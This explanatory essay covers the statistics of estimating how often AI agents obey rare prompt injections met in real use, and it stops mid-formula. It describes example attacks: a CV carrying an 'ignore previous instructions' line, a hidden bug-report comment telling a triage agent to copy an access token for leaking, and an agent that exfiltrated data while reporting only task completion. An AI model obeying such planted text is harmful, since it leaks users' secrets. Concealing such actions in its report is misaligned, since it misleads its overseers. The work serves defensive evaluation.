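# Estimating how well AI agents resist prompt injection from rare attacks in real use

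## What an unplanned attack can reveal about an agent

An AI agent is a language model that reads material, much of it written by strangers, and uses tools to take actions such as browsing, running commands or sending messages. Prompt injection, a name that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the user types the attack, typically to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text somewhere an agent will read it while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. An agent can come across an indirect injection by chance during ordinary work, and these encounters may provide evidence of how well it resists.

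In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruiters who ask a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a more dangerous case on GitHub, the site where software projects keep their code and discuss bugs. In July 2026 somebody filed a bug report with Google's gemini-cli project. The website shows only a routine complaint about API keys that contain special characters, but the raw text, which the project's agents receive, also contains a hidden comment. The comment is addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate reports. It describes a made-up "maintenance verification mode" and instructs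 the agent to run a command that would copy the project's access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

An attack like this is attractive evidence because its author had a particular working agent in mind and knew the name of one of its real tools. But the text of the bug report establishes only that an attack was there, not how the agent responded. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, accordingly treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events.

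### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Programmers have solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an input such as a search box, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the data, so the database never executes the data. Language models have no such separation. The developer's rules, the user's request and the web page all arrive as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C therefore doubts that anyone will stop prompt injection the way parameterised queries stop SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that someone without them can trick it into misusing.

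Developers use markers to show the model which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and the model is supposed to treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which source it attributes a passage to. The models relied largely on how the passage sounded, so they attributed text from a tool to the user when it sounded like a user. The stronger this confusion was, the more often the attack worked.

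*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a compatible engineering view that delimiters, role labels and warnings are useful but create no hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation.

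The proof rules out a guarantee, but the failure rate could still be one in two or one in a million, and training has lowered it a long way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with an automated attacker that OpenAI built for the purpose. The share of indirect injections that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. The useful question about any current agent is therefore how often it fails against the attacks it actually meets.

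### Encounters, susceptibility and field failures

Three rates are easily confused. An encounter is one occasion on which an agent in real use reads a text containing an injection, and the encounter rate is the number of encounters per item read, for example per million web pages. Susceptibility is the probability that an agent, given an encounter, would carry out the injected instruction if no safeguard stopped it. Safeguards are the protections around the model, such as filters, monitors and requests for the user's approval. The field failure rate is the number of injected instructions that agents carry out in real use, per task or per item read, excluding actions that a safeguard blocks.

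An agent may never take in an attack that a test includes. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a test suite with 43 attacks and found that 39 of them had never reached the agent. The software planted an attack only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and raised no error, and the suite still counted all 39 as attacks that the agent had faced.

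The same thing can happen in the field. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources for injections. About half of the injections they found were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page itself. An agent whose software passes on only the text of the page does not encounter those injections.

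Susceptibility is an average over whatever attacks turn up, and these differ greatly. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, a plausible note about restructuring materials that contained instructions for an "assistant tool". In testing, it succeeded 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT for deep research on the day's emails. A susceptibility of about 2% over 80 encounters could mean 80 attacks that each work one time in fifty, or three attacks as effective as that email and 77 that almost never work. In the second case, susceptibility over the next 80 encounters might be very different.

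An agent can also fail to follow an injected instruction for reasons unrelated to resistance. Shaw tested one small model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, on ten trivial tasks that involved no attack, and it produced no valid tool calls. Attacks on it would have had a very low success rate, but Shaw classes its security as unmeasurable. A model can also identify a malicious instruction and obey it anyway. Khodayari and colleagues saw this in six of 5,200 runs in which models summarised pages containing real injections.

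### From hostile text to a recorded failure

What an operator has in hand at the end of a month is usually none of these rates. It is a log with some number of known failures in it, very often zero. A chain of five factors connects the log to the agent:

expected recorded failures = items read × encounter rate × susceptibility × share that safeguards let through × share recorded

The middle three factors multiplied together give the field failure rate per item.

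An illustrative example shows how few injections lead to a failure that somebody notices. A fleet of agents reads 10 million web pages, of which 8 per million carry an injection. That rate is close to the 9,676 affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed among their 1.2 billion addresses. Every injection reaches the model. Safeguards stop half of the injected instructions that the agent would otherwise carry out, and a quarter of the remaining failures are recorded and recognized as failures. The last two shares are invented, as are the two susceptibility values in the table.

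| Step | Susceptibility 2% | Susceptibility 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Encounters | 80 | 80 |
| Instructions the agent would carry out | 1.6 | 16 |
| Failures that get past the safeguards | 0.8 | 8 |
| Failures recorded | 0.2 | 2 |
| Probability of an empty log | 82% | 14% |

The last row comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected count is λ, the probability of seeing none is e^−λ, which is 0.82 for λ = 0.2 and 0.14 for λ = 2.

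The operator should expect an empty log from the better agent, but one in seven fleets of the much worse agent would also produce one. An empty log is about six times as probable at 2% as at 20%, so it is some evidence that the agent is the better one. Even after 10 million pages, that is weak support for trusting an agent with a bank account.

This assumes that the operator knows the other four factors, but operators usually know only the first and guess at the rest. Guessing makes the problem worse because the expected count depends only on the product of the factors. The four fleets below, again illustrative, each read 10 million pages and have an expected count of 0.2 recorded failures.

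| Why the log is nearly empty | Encounters per million pages | Susceptibility | Let through by safeguards | Recorded | Failures that happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 8 | 2% | 50% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Few attacks | 0.8 | 20% | 50% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Strong safeguards | 8 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Poor detection | 8 | 20% | 50% | 2.5% | 8 |

An analyst can't distinguish these fleets using the log. But the fleet with few attacks will have serious problems as soon as more attackers target it, and the fleet with poor detection already has ten times as many failures as the others.

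The explanations other than a strong agent are all plausible. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stated that the company had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". That may have changed since, but Nakibly and Babo still put the rate at only about one attack in 3.3 million GitHub items.

As for safeguards, OpenAI's 2026 post on agent design describes the two stages at work in ChatGPT. Most of the attacks that the company knows of fail because the model refuses. When the model does go along, a check named Safe Url is meant to notice that information from the conversation is about to leave for a third party, and it then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. (The attacks that the company knows of have, of course, already passed through the last link of the chain.)

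Poor detection is probably the most worrying of the three. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to look only at an agent's final response, because the full history of its actions is too long and complex to check well. They ran a public contest in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the final response also gave no sign of it. Contestants still produced 8,648 successful attacks. Shaw also found an attack that left no sign in the final response, although the test did not require this. One of 43 attacks on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra with no safeguards in place succeeded, and the agent sent the data out and then reported only that the user's own task was complete. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, but that report would have given the user no reason to complain.

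### What evidence bears on each link

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each share is measured among the cases that survived the previous step. For example, the share of attacks that safeguards let through must be measured among the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A filter that catches 90% of injections could still be nearly useless if the 90% were crude ones that the model would have ignored anyway.

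*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested for this with two detectors in production use. The attacks they missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and those they caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The detectors were therefore about as likely to catch a harmless attack as a dangerous one, and they stopped only about a third of the attacks that would have worked. For detectors like these, the illustrative 50% in the chain should be nearer 67%.

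Hardly any evidence covers more than one link. The operator's usage data gives the number of items read. Scans of web pages or GitHub issues help estimate the encounter rate, to the extent that agents read the sort of material scanned. Benchmarks, contests and replays (in a replay, researchers test a model in a sealed environment on an attack collected in the wild) help estimate susceptibility, though the attacks in benchmarks and contests are seldom the ones in circulation.

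The natural evidence about safeguards is the same test run with and without them. VentureBeat reported such a pair of results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model. In a test on a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Each figure covers a run of up to 200 attempts, so their ratio is not the share of single attacks that the safeguards let through, and it would be a mistake to use it as that share in the chain.

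Incident reports and user complaints can help estimate the final link only when combined with other evidence, because the share recorded is a share of all failures, including those nobody noticed. Logs can help if they record more than completed failures. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, reasoning that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Shaw's test software stores every blocked call, which makes it possible to distinguish an attack that a safeguard stopped from one that the agent never tried to carry out. In the 10-million-page example, the safeguards stop an average of 0.8 actions when susceptibility is 2% and 8 when it is 20%. If the operator had kept a complete record of those stopped actions, the record for the more susceptible agent would have been empty about once in 3,000 times.

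## What few or no recorded failures prove

Suppose the operator of the 10-million-page fleet manages to find all 80 encounters and confirms that the agent never tried to carry out an injected instruction. The observed failure rate is 0%. But an agent with a susceptibility of 1% would have a 45% chance of getting through 80 encounters without failing, so 0% is a poor estimate of susceptibility. It is more useful to ask how high susceptibility could be before 80 encounters without a failure became surprising.

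### Upper bounds

If susceptibility is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is surprising if its probability is below 5%. The highest susceptibility that the record does not contradict is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 80, that is 3.7%. This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it.

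Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Surgeons who reported operations without a single death were still neglecting it in 1995, when *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, recommended it to them for series of more than 30 patients. For 80 encounters the rule gives 3.75%, which is close enough to the exact answer. For ten it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

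The rule also helps in planning a test. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often an agent's actions do damage, uses it to set the number of runs per condition. Claiming a damage probability under 1% requires a few hundred runs, all without damage, and the exact minimum is 299.

The 95% upper bound of 3.7% means that if susceptibility were above 3.7%, the chance of seeing no failures in 80 encounters would be less than 5%. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that susceptibility is below 3.7%. Some papers instead report the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7 and raises the bound for 80 encounters to 4.5%. The bound is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent with a susceptibility of exactly 3.7% has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 80 encounters.

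For a record of n trials with k failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to decide whether to accept control software from a vendor who won't reveal how it works. The paper computes it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. It avoids the more familiar intervals based on the normal distribution because they are unreliable for failure rates near zero. With no failures, for example, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero.

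### When the log keeps only failures

An operator who knows how many pages the agents read, but not how many attacks they met, can still use the Poisson distribution to bound the failure rate per page. If recorded failures occur at a rate of λ per million pages, the probability of recording none in T million pages is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of λ = 3.0/T. An empty log after 10 million pages therefore bounds the recorded failure rate at 0.3 per million pages. If the log captures a quarter of all failures, as in the running example, the bound on the field failure rate is 1.2 per million pages.

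That bound holds however many attacks there were, so it is a good way to judge how much harm the agent has been doing under present conditions. To judge how well the agent resists, the operator must also account for the other steps between an attack and a recorded failure. In the example, half of a quarter, or one in eight, of the instructions that the agent would carry out end up as recorded failures. With 80 encounters, the expected number of recorded failures is 80 × 1/8 × susceptibility, or 10 times the susceptibility. With no recorded failures, the upper bound on that number is 3.0, so susceptibility could be as high as 30%.

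The same calculation works for a log with a few failures. The second column below gives the Poisson value that replaces the 3 in the rule of three.

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the expected count | Bound on susceptibility, all 80 encounters known | Bound on susceptibility, one failure in eight recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.7% | 30% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.8% | 47% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.7% | 63% |

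The last column also assumes that the operator is right about the 80 encounters. If there were only eight, an agent that obeyed every injection it read would still leave an empty log about a third of the time, so an empty log would put no bound on susceptibility.

OpenAI's automated attacker got past GPT-6 Astra about once in 480 attempts. To show that an agent does as well against the attacks it meets in use, an operator with no other evidence would need about 1,400 encounters without a failure. At eight attacks per million pages, the agent would have to read 180 million pages if the operator can observe every outcome, and 1.4 billion if only one failure in eight leaves a trace. These figures assume the attacks are independent, and attacks copied from one template provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

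Bounding a failure rate requires knowing the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) collects zero or near-zero results published by AI developers, some of which don't include that number. In those cases, a reported 0% might be a small rate rounded down. Other results count challenges rather than attempts. One report on Google's Gemini treats a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Putting such a count directly into the formula would wrongly treat each challenge as a single independent trial.

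When an attack needs several steps, a bound on its chance of success in one attempt does not extend simply to many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task made up of ordered steps. In their example, the agent fails ten times out of ten at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that bound for only ten attempts. The attack on gemini-cli also had at least two steps, copying the token and then leaking it. If the copy stays in place after the second step fails, the attacker has kept some progress.

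### Adding prior knowledge

Most people who deploy an agent have some idea of its susceptibility before they look at the log. Bayesian inference combines that idea with the data to give a probability that susceptibility lies below some value.

The usual prior for a probability such as susceptibility is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which works roughly as if the analyst had already seen a failures in a + b encounters. After k failures in n further encounters, the new distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). For a rate per million pages, the usual prior is a gamma distribution. A prior equivalent to one failure in 5 million pages, followed by 10 million pages without a failure, gives an estimate of one failure in 15 million pages.

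The table shows what four priors become after 80 clean encounters. Statisticians often use the first two when they want to assume as little as possible. The other two represent an analyst who trusts a good benchmark result and an analyst who trusts a bad result.

| Prior | Roughly equivalent to having seen | Mean after 80 clean encounters | 95% probability that susceptibility is below |
|---|---|---|---|
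| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | half a failure in one encounter | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Beta(1, 1) | one failure in two | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Beta(1, 99) | one failure in 100 | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Beta(20, 80) | 20 failures in 100 | 11% | 15% |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 20, and even those from the two supposedly neutral priors differ by a factor of two. More trials without failures would not close that twofold gap. With no failures, the mean is a/(a + b + n), so when a + b is small compared with n, halving a roughly halves the estimate, however large n becomes. Ten failures would nearly close the gap, because the numerators would then be 10.5 and 11.

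The choice of prior also affects predictions. After 80 clean encounters, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a 50% chance that the next 80 will be clean too, while Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 71%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest value such a prediction can take across a set of priors.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use their prior knowledge and state that they have done so. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, has 167 patients receive a new X-ray dye, with no serious reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. But the old dye caused such a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might reasonably expect about the same from the new one before seeing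 the data, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. With that prior, the same data give an estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

Cautious estimates can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as a "conservative" estimate of the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The conservative estimate assumed a higher false-positive rate, which made her positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

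An operator can make the same mistake with agents. Suppose an investigation finds that agents elsewhere in the company would have carried out 16 injected instructions, and the operator wants to estimate how many attacks there were. Dividing 16 by the upper bound of 3.7% gives about 430, while dividing by the uniform prior's mean of 1.2% gives about 1,300. The upper bound is pessimistic about the agent, so dividing by it gives an optimistic estimate of the number of attacks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that multiplying several rule-of-three bounds together, as an operator might along the whole chain of estimates, gives a result far more pessimistic than any 95% bound should be.

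### Assuming the worst consistent prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have for decades had to judge systems with no recorded failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that through operation alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Assessors therefore also need other evidence, such as the quality of the design and the results of earlier verification, but they can seldom turn this evidence into a complete prior distribution without inventing parts of the prior.

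Conservative Bayesian inference grew out of *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal, rather than a full prior. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method searches for the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after updating on the data.

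Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what this worst prior looks like. After a clean record it consists of just two points. The assessor's confidence, θ, sits exactly at the goal, ε, which is the worst value that the stated belief allows. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above the claimed bound, p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence left in the claim after n clean trials is then

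θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table applies this formula to the running example, for an operator whose goal is a susceptibility of 0.2%.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | 95% bound, all 80 encounters known | 95% bound, empty log only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 29% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 50% |

An operator with good grounds for 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.2% gets a much tighter bound than the rule of three gives, while a sceptic gets a looser one. Most of the difference comes from the prior, so the 90% has to be justified. For agents, that justification would have to come mainly from tests, and it is uncertain how well test results carry over to real use. No number of clean encounters can support a claim below 0.2%, because the operator stated no belief about lower values.

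The method is easy to misuse because the worst prior for one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, is generally not the worst for another, such as the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the first prior for the second quantity makes the result too optimistic. The formula above also assumes that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption.

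After the first failure, an assessor's conclusions can depend on how much detail the records give. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain confidence after enough further operation without failures, but one who also knows which kind it was may never regain it. Unless they can defend a minimum rate for each kind, their stated beliefs allow for the possibility that an acceptable monitor almost never fails in that way, and in that worst case a single failure is decisive evidence against the monitor. The vaguer record therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor is trying to be conservative. Agent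 logs can cause the same problem if they record that an injection succeeded but not whether the agent leaked a password or added a harmless sentence to a summary.

### How far a clean result should shift an opinion

A bound shows which values remain plausible. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view of an agent over another. It is the probability of the result if the agent is bad divided by the probability of that result if the agent is good. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither view.

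*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for tests in which a model answers harmful prompts, and the same arithmetic applies to encounters. AdvBench, one of the best-known test sets, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520, and getting that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts. A clean result on the 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for a failure rate of one in 1,000 against one in 2,000, so a person who began with even odds would still give the worse rate a probability of 43%.

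One observed failure in the same test has a ratio of 1.54, which would move that person to 61%. The single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result here, but this depends on how common failures are. For a choice between a rate and half that rate, Kaur derives that the two results carry equal weight when the higher rate is approximately ln 2 divided by the number of trials, which is 1.33 failures per 1,000 for 520 prompts. One failure outweighs a clean result below that rate, but above it the clean result weighs more because failures should have been common enough to show up. At more than twice that rate, a single failure counts in the model's favour. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, for example, one failure in 520 is fewer than expected at either rate.

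For 80 known encounters, the crossing point is about 0.9%, so an operator deciding between a susceptibility of 2% and one of 1% is above it. A clean record has a ratio of 0.44, which is moderately informative, while a single failure has a ratio of 0.90, which is hardly informative. If the operator has only the failure log, one recorded failure is more informative, with a ratio of 1.8, than an empty log, with a ratio of 0.90. People who react strongly to a single incident after months without one may therefore be reasoning quite well, because those months were only weak evidence.

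The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If deploying a bad model is 100 times as harmful as delaying a good one, and the model is equally likely to be bad or good at the start, Kaur calculates that the likelihood ratio of bad to good has to fall to 0.01 to justify deployment. Reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without a failure if a bad model fails 1% of the time and a good one fails half as often. If the bad model's failure rate is 0.01%, it takes 92,097. At eight encounters per million pages, an agent would have to read about 114 million pages to have 915 encounters.

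A better way to get strong evidence is to use attacks that succeed much more often against bad agents than good ones. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would be no evidence at all. Eighty encounters with crude injections that every current agent ignores also give no evidence about which agent is better, even though the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3.7% on the injections' success rate. That bound is correct for crude injections, but it would be a mistake to apply it to well-made ones. Kaur recommends checking how well an attack separates good models from bad by trying it on a model already known to be vulnerable.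 Developers rarely report having done this.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

Carmakers faced a similar problem a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States, the human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used the zero-failure bound, rearranged as C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence level, R is the probability of completing a mile without a fatal failure, and n is the number of miles. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

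Prior knowledge also changes these figures. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

A fleet of 100 cars is small, and a larger one would cover the 8.8 billion miles sooner. On a mailing list for system safety engineers, one participant in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would take 14 years. Agents can accumulate exposure even more easily. If the example fleet reads 10 million pages a month, it will reach 275 million in a little over two years.

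But a page tests an agent much less than a mile tests a driver, because any mile can expose bad driving, while only about eight pages in a million test resistance to injection. At that rate, 275 million pages contain some 2,200 attacks, enough to put an upper bound of 0.14% on susceptibility if the agent resists every attack and the operator can see every outcome. If attacks are a tenth as common, the bound rises to 1.4%, and the operator may not know which rate applies. Outcomes are also harder to see than on the road. Road deaths seldom go unnoticed, although Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that official figures understate injuries by 25% and crashes by 60%. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a hijacked agent goes unnoticed.

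There is also no agreed limit on how often an agent may follow injected instructions. Kalra and Paddock could measure self-driving cars against human drivers, a standard that most people would accept as a minimum. A single limit for prompt injection would be odd, because failures range from a slanted summary to leaked credentials for a software project.

Inferring safety from a clean record also assumes that nothing changes. On the mailing list, Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) defended Kalra and Paddock's reasoning as a straightforward inference for a car and a pattern of use that stay the same. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many clean miles an updated version needs. Suppose version A has passed with 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no less safe, B needs another 19 million. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs 170 million. Developers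 often replace the models behind agents, and attackers, unlike driving hazards such as bad weather, look for weaknesses in the new models.

Agents are much easier to test than cars, because a replayed injection is the same text that the agent would have met in use, while a simulated road only approximates a real one. Nobody gets hurt if the agent obeys the replayed injection. Kalra and Paddock concluded that carmakers could not drive enough miles to demonstrate safety and would have to develop other ways of doing so. Operators of agents can already run thousands of attacks without waiting for them to occur in real use.

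## When attacks come in groups, change over time or adapt

The bounds in the previous section assume that every attack is an independent trial, that the agent's probability of failing stays constant, and that future attacks will resemble past ones. All three assumptions are doubtful for prompt injection. One person can plant the same text on fifty pages, a developer can replace the model while the data is being collected, and attackers can drop a method that doesn't work. Statisticians have workable corrections for grouped attacks and for changes over time, but much less to offer when attackers adapt.

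### Groups of related attacks

Suppose the 80 encounters in the running example came from eight templates, and the agents met each template ten times. An agent that resists a template once will probably resist it again, so the tenth copy provides less evidence than the first. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how much less. It is 0 if attacks from the same template are no more alike in their outcomes than attacks from different templates, and 1 if all the attacks from a template succeed or fail together. For clusters of m attacks each, the design effect is

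1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent attacks that would provide as much evidence.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of attacks | 95% upper bound on susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 29 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 19% |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 31% |

These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial, a common model of grouped outcomes, would give a bound of about 7% instead of 10% for ρ = 0.2.

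The larger difficulty is choosing ρ. It can't be estimated from a record without failures, since every outcome is the same. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to trials that assign whole classes of students to a treatment, puts most values between 0 and 0.2. Copies of one text are probably more alike than students in one class, so ρ for attacks could be much higher.

Grouping can greatly increase standard errors even on ordinary AI benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors that allow for groups with standard errors that ignore them. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9, so nine questions gave roughly as much information as one independent question. On RACE-H, another reading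 test, the design effect was only 1.2.

With no failures, Miller's corrected standard error and the naive one are both zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that neither standard error gave reliable intervals on small grouped data. They recommend Bayesian models for such data and simulated one that gives each group its own success rate.

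Real groups also differ in size. If 45 of the 80 encounters come from one template and the other 35 attacks are unrelated, the average cluster has 2.2 attacks. With ρ = 0.2, using the average cluster size gives an effective sample of 64. The educational guide recommends the average only when sizes vary little, and offers the largest cluster size as the cautious choice, which here gives an effective sample of 8.

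An analyst who doesn't want to guess ρ can count clusters instead of attacks, which amounts to assuming ρ is 1. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether chatbots refer distressed users to professional help, did this with prompts that rephrased the same symptoms. It averaged the results within each of 42 symptom groups and treated the averages as 42 observations.

Counting clusters changes the question slightly, from the share of encounters that succeed to the share of templates that do. It can also be too pessimistic, because an agent may resist one copy of a template and obey the next. Models choose their words partly at random, and small changes in wording matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed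 the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One question about spreading xenophobia had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model, while its most effective rewrite had a 19% chance. If injections behave similarly, ten reworded copies provide more evidence than one text repeated ten times.

Related outcomes can also come in streaks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters: x, the overall failure probability, and λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is

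(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

When λ equals x, this reduces to (1 − x)^n. An agent with a susceptibility of 3.7% then has a 5% chance of a clean record over 80 encounters. The chance rises to 21% if λ is 0.5 and to 71% if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, the agent either always fails or never does, so 80,000 clean encounters are no more informative than one.

Salako and Zhao show that a conservative assessor who gives any weight to such streaks first gains confidence as clean trials accumulate, then loses it. After a very long clean record, the assessor starts to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checks are missing failures. An operator whose log shows no successful attacks should suspect the same.

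### Records from before an update

Suppose the developer replaces the model after the 80 clean encounters, and the new version has ten clean encounters. If the operator restarts the count, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the new version's susceptibility is below 24%. Pooling all 90 encounters would lower that bound to 3.2%, but this is valid only if the update didn't change susceptibility. The new version has to read another 10 million pages to match the old version's record, and the developer may well replace it before then.

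The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced, gives old data partial weight by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. The likelihood of 80 clean encounters is (1 − p)^80, and raising that to the power 0.25 gives (1 − p)^20, so the old record counts as 20 encounters.

| Weight on the old record | Clean encounters counted | 95% probability that susceptibility is below |
|---|---|---|
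| 0 | 10 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 30 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 90 | 3.2% |

The best weight depends on how much the versions differ. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for it. For a single probability such as susceptibility, N old encounters should count as E, where

1/E = 1/N + 2D

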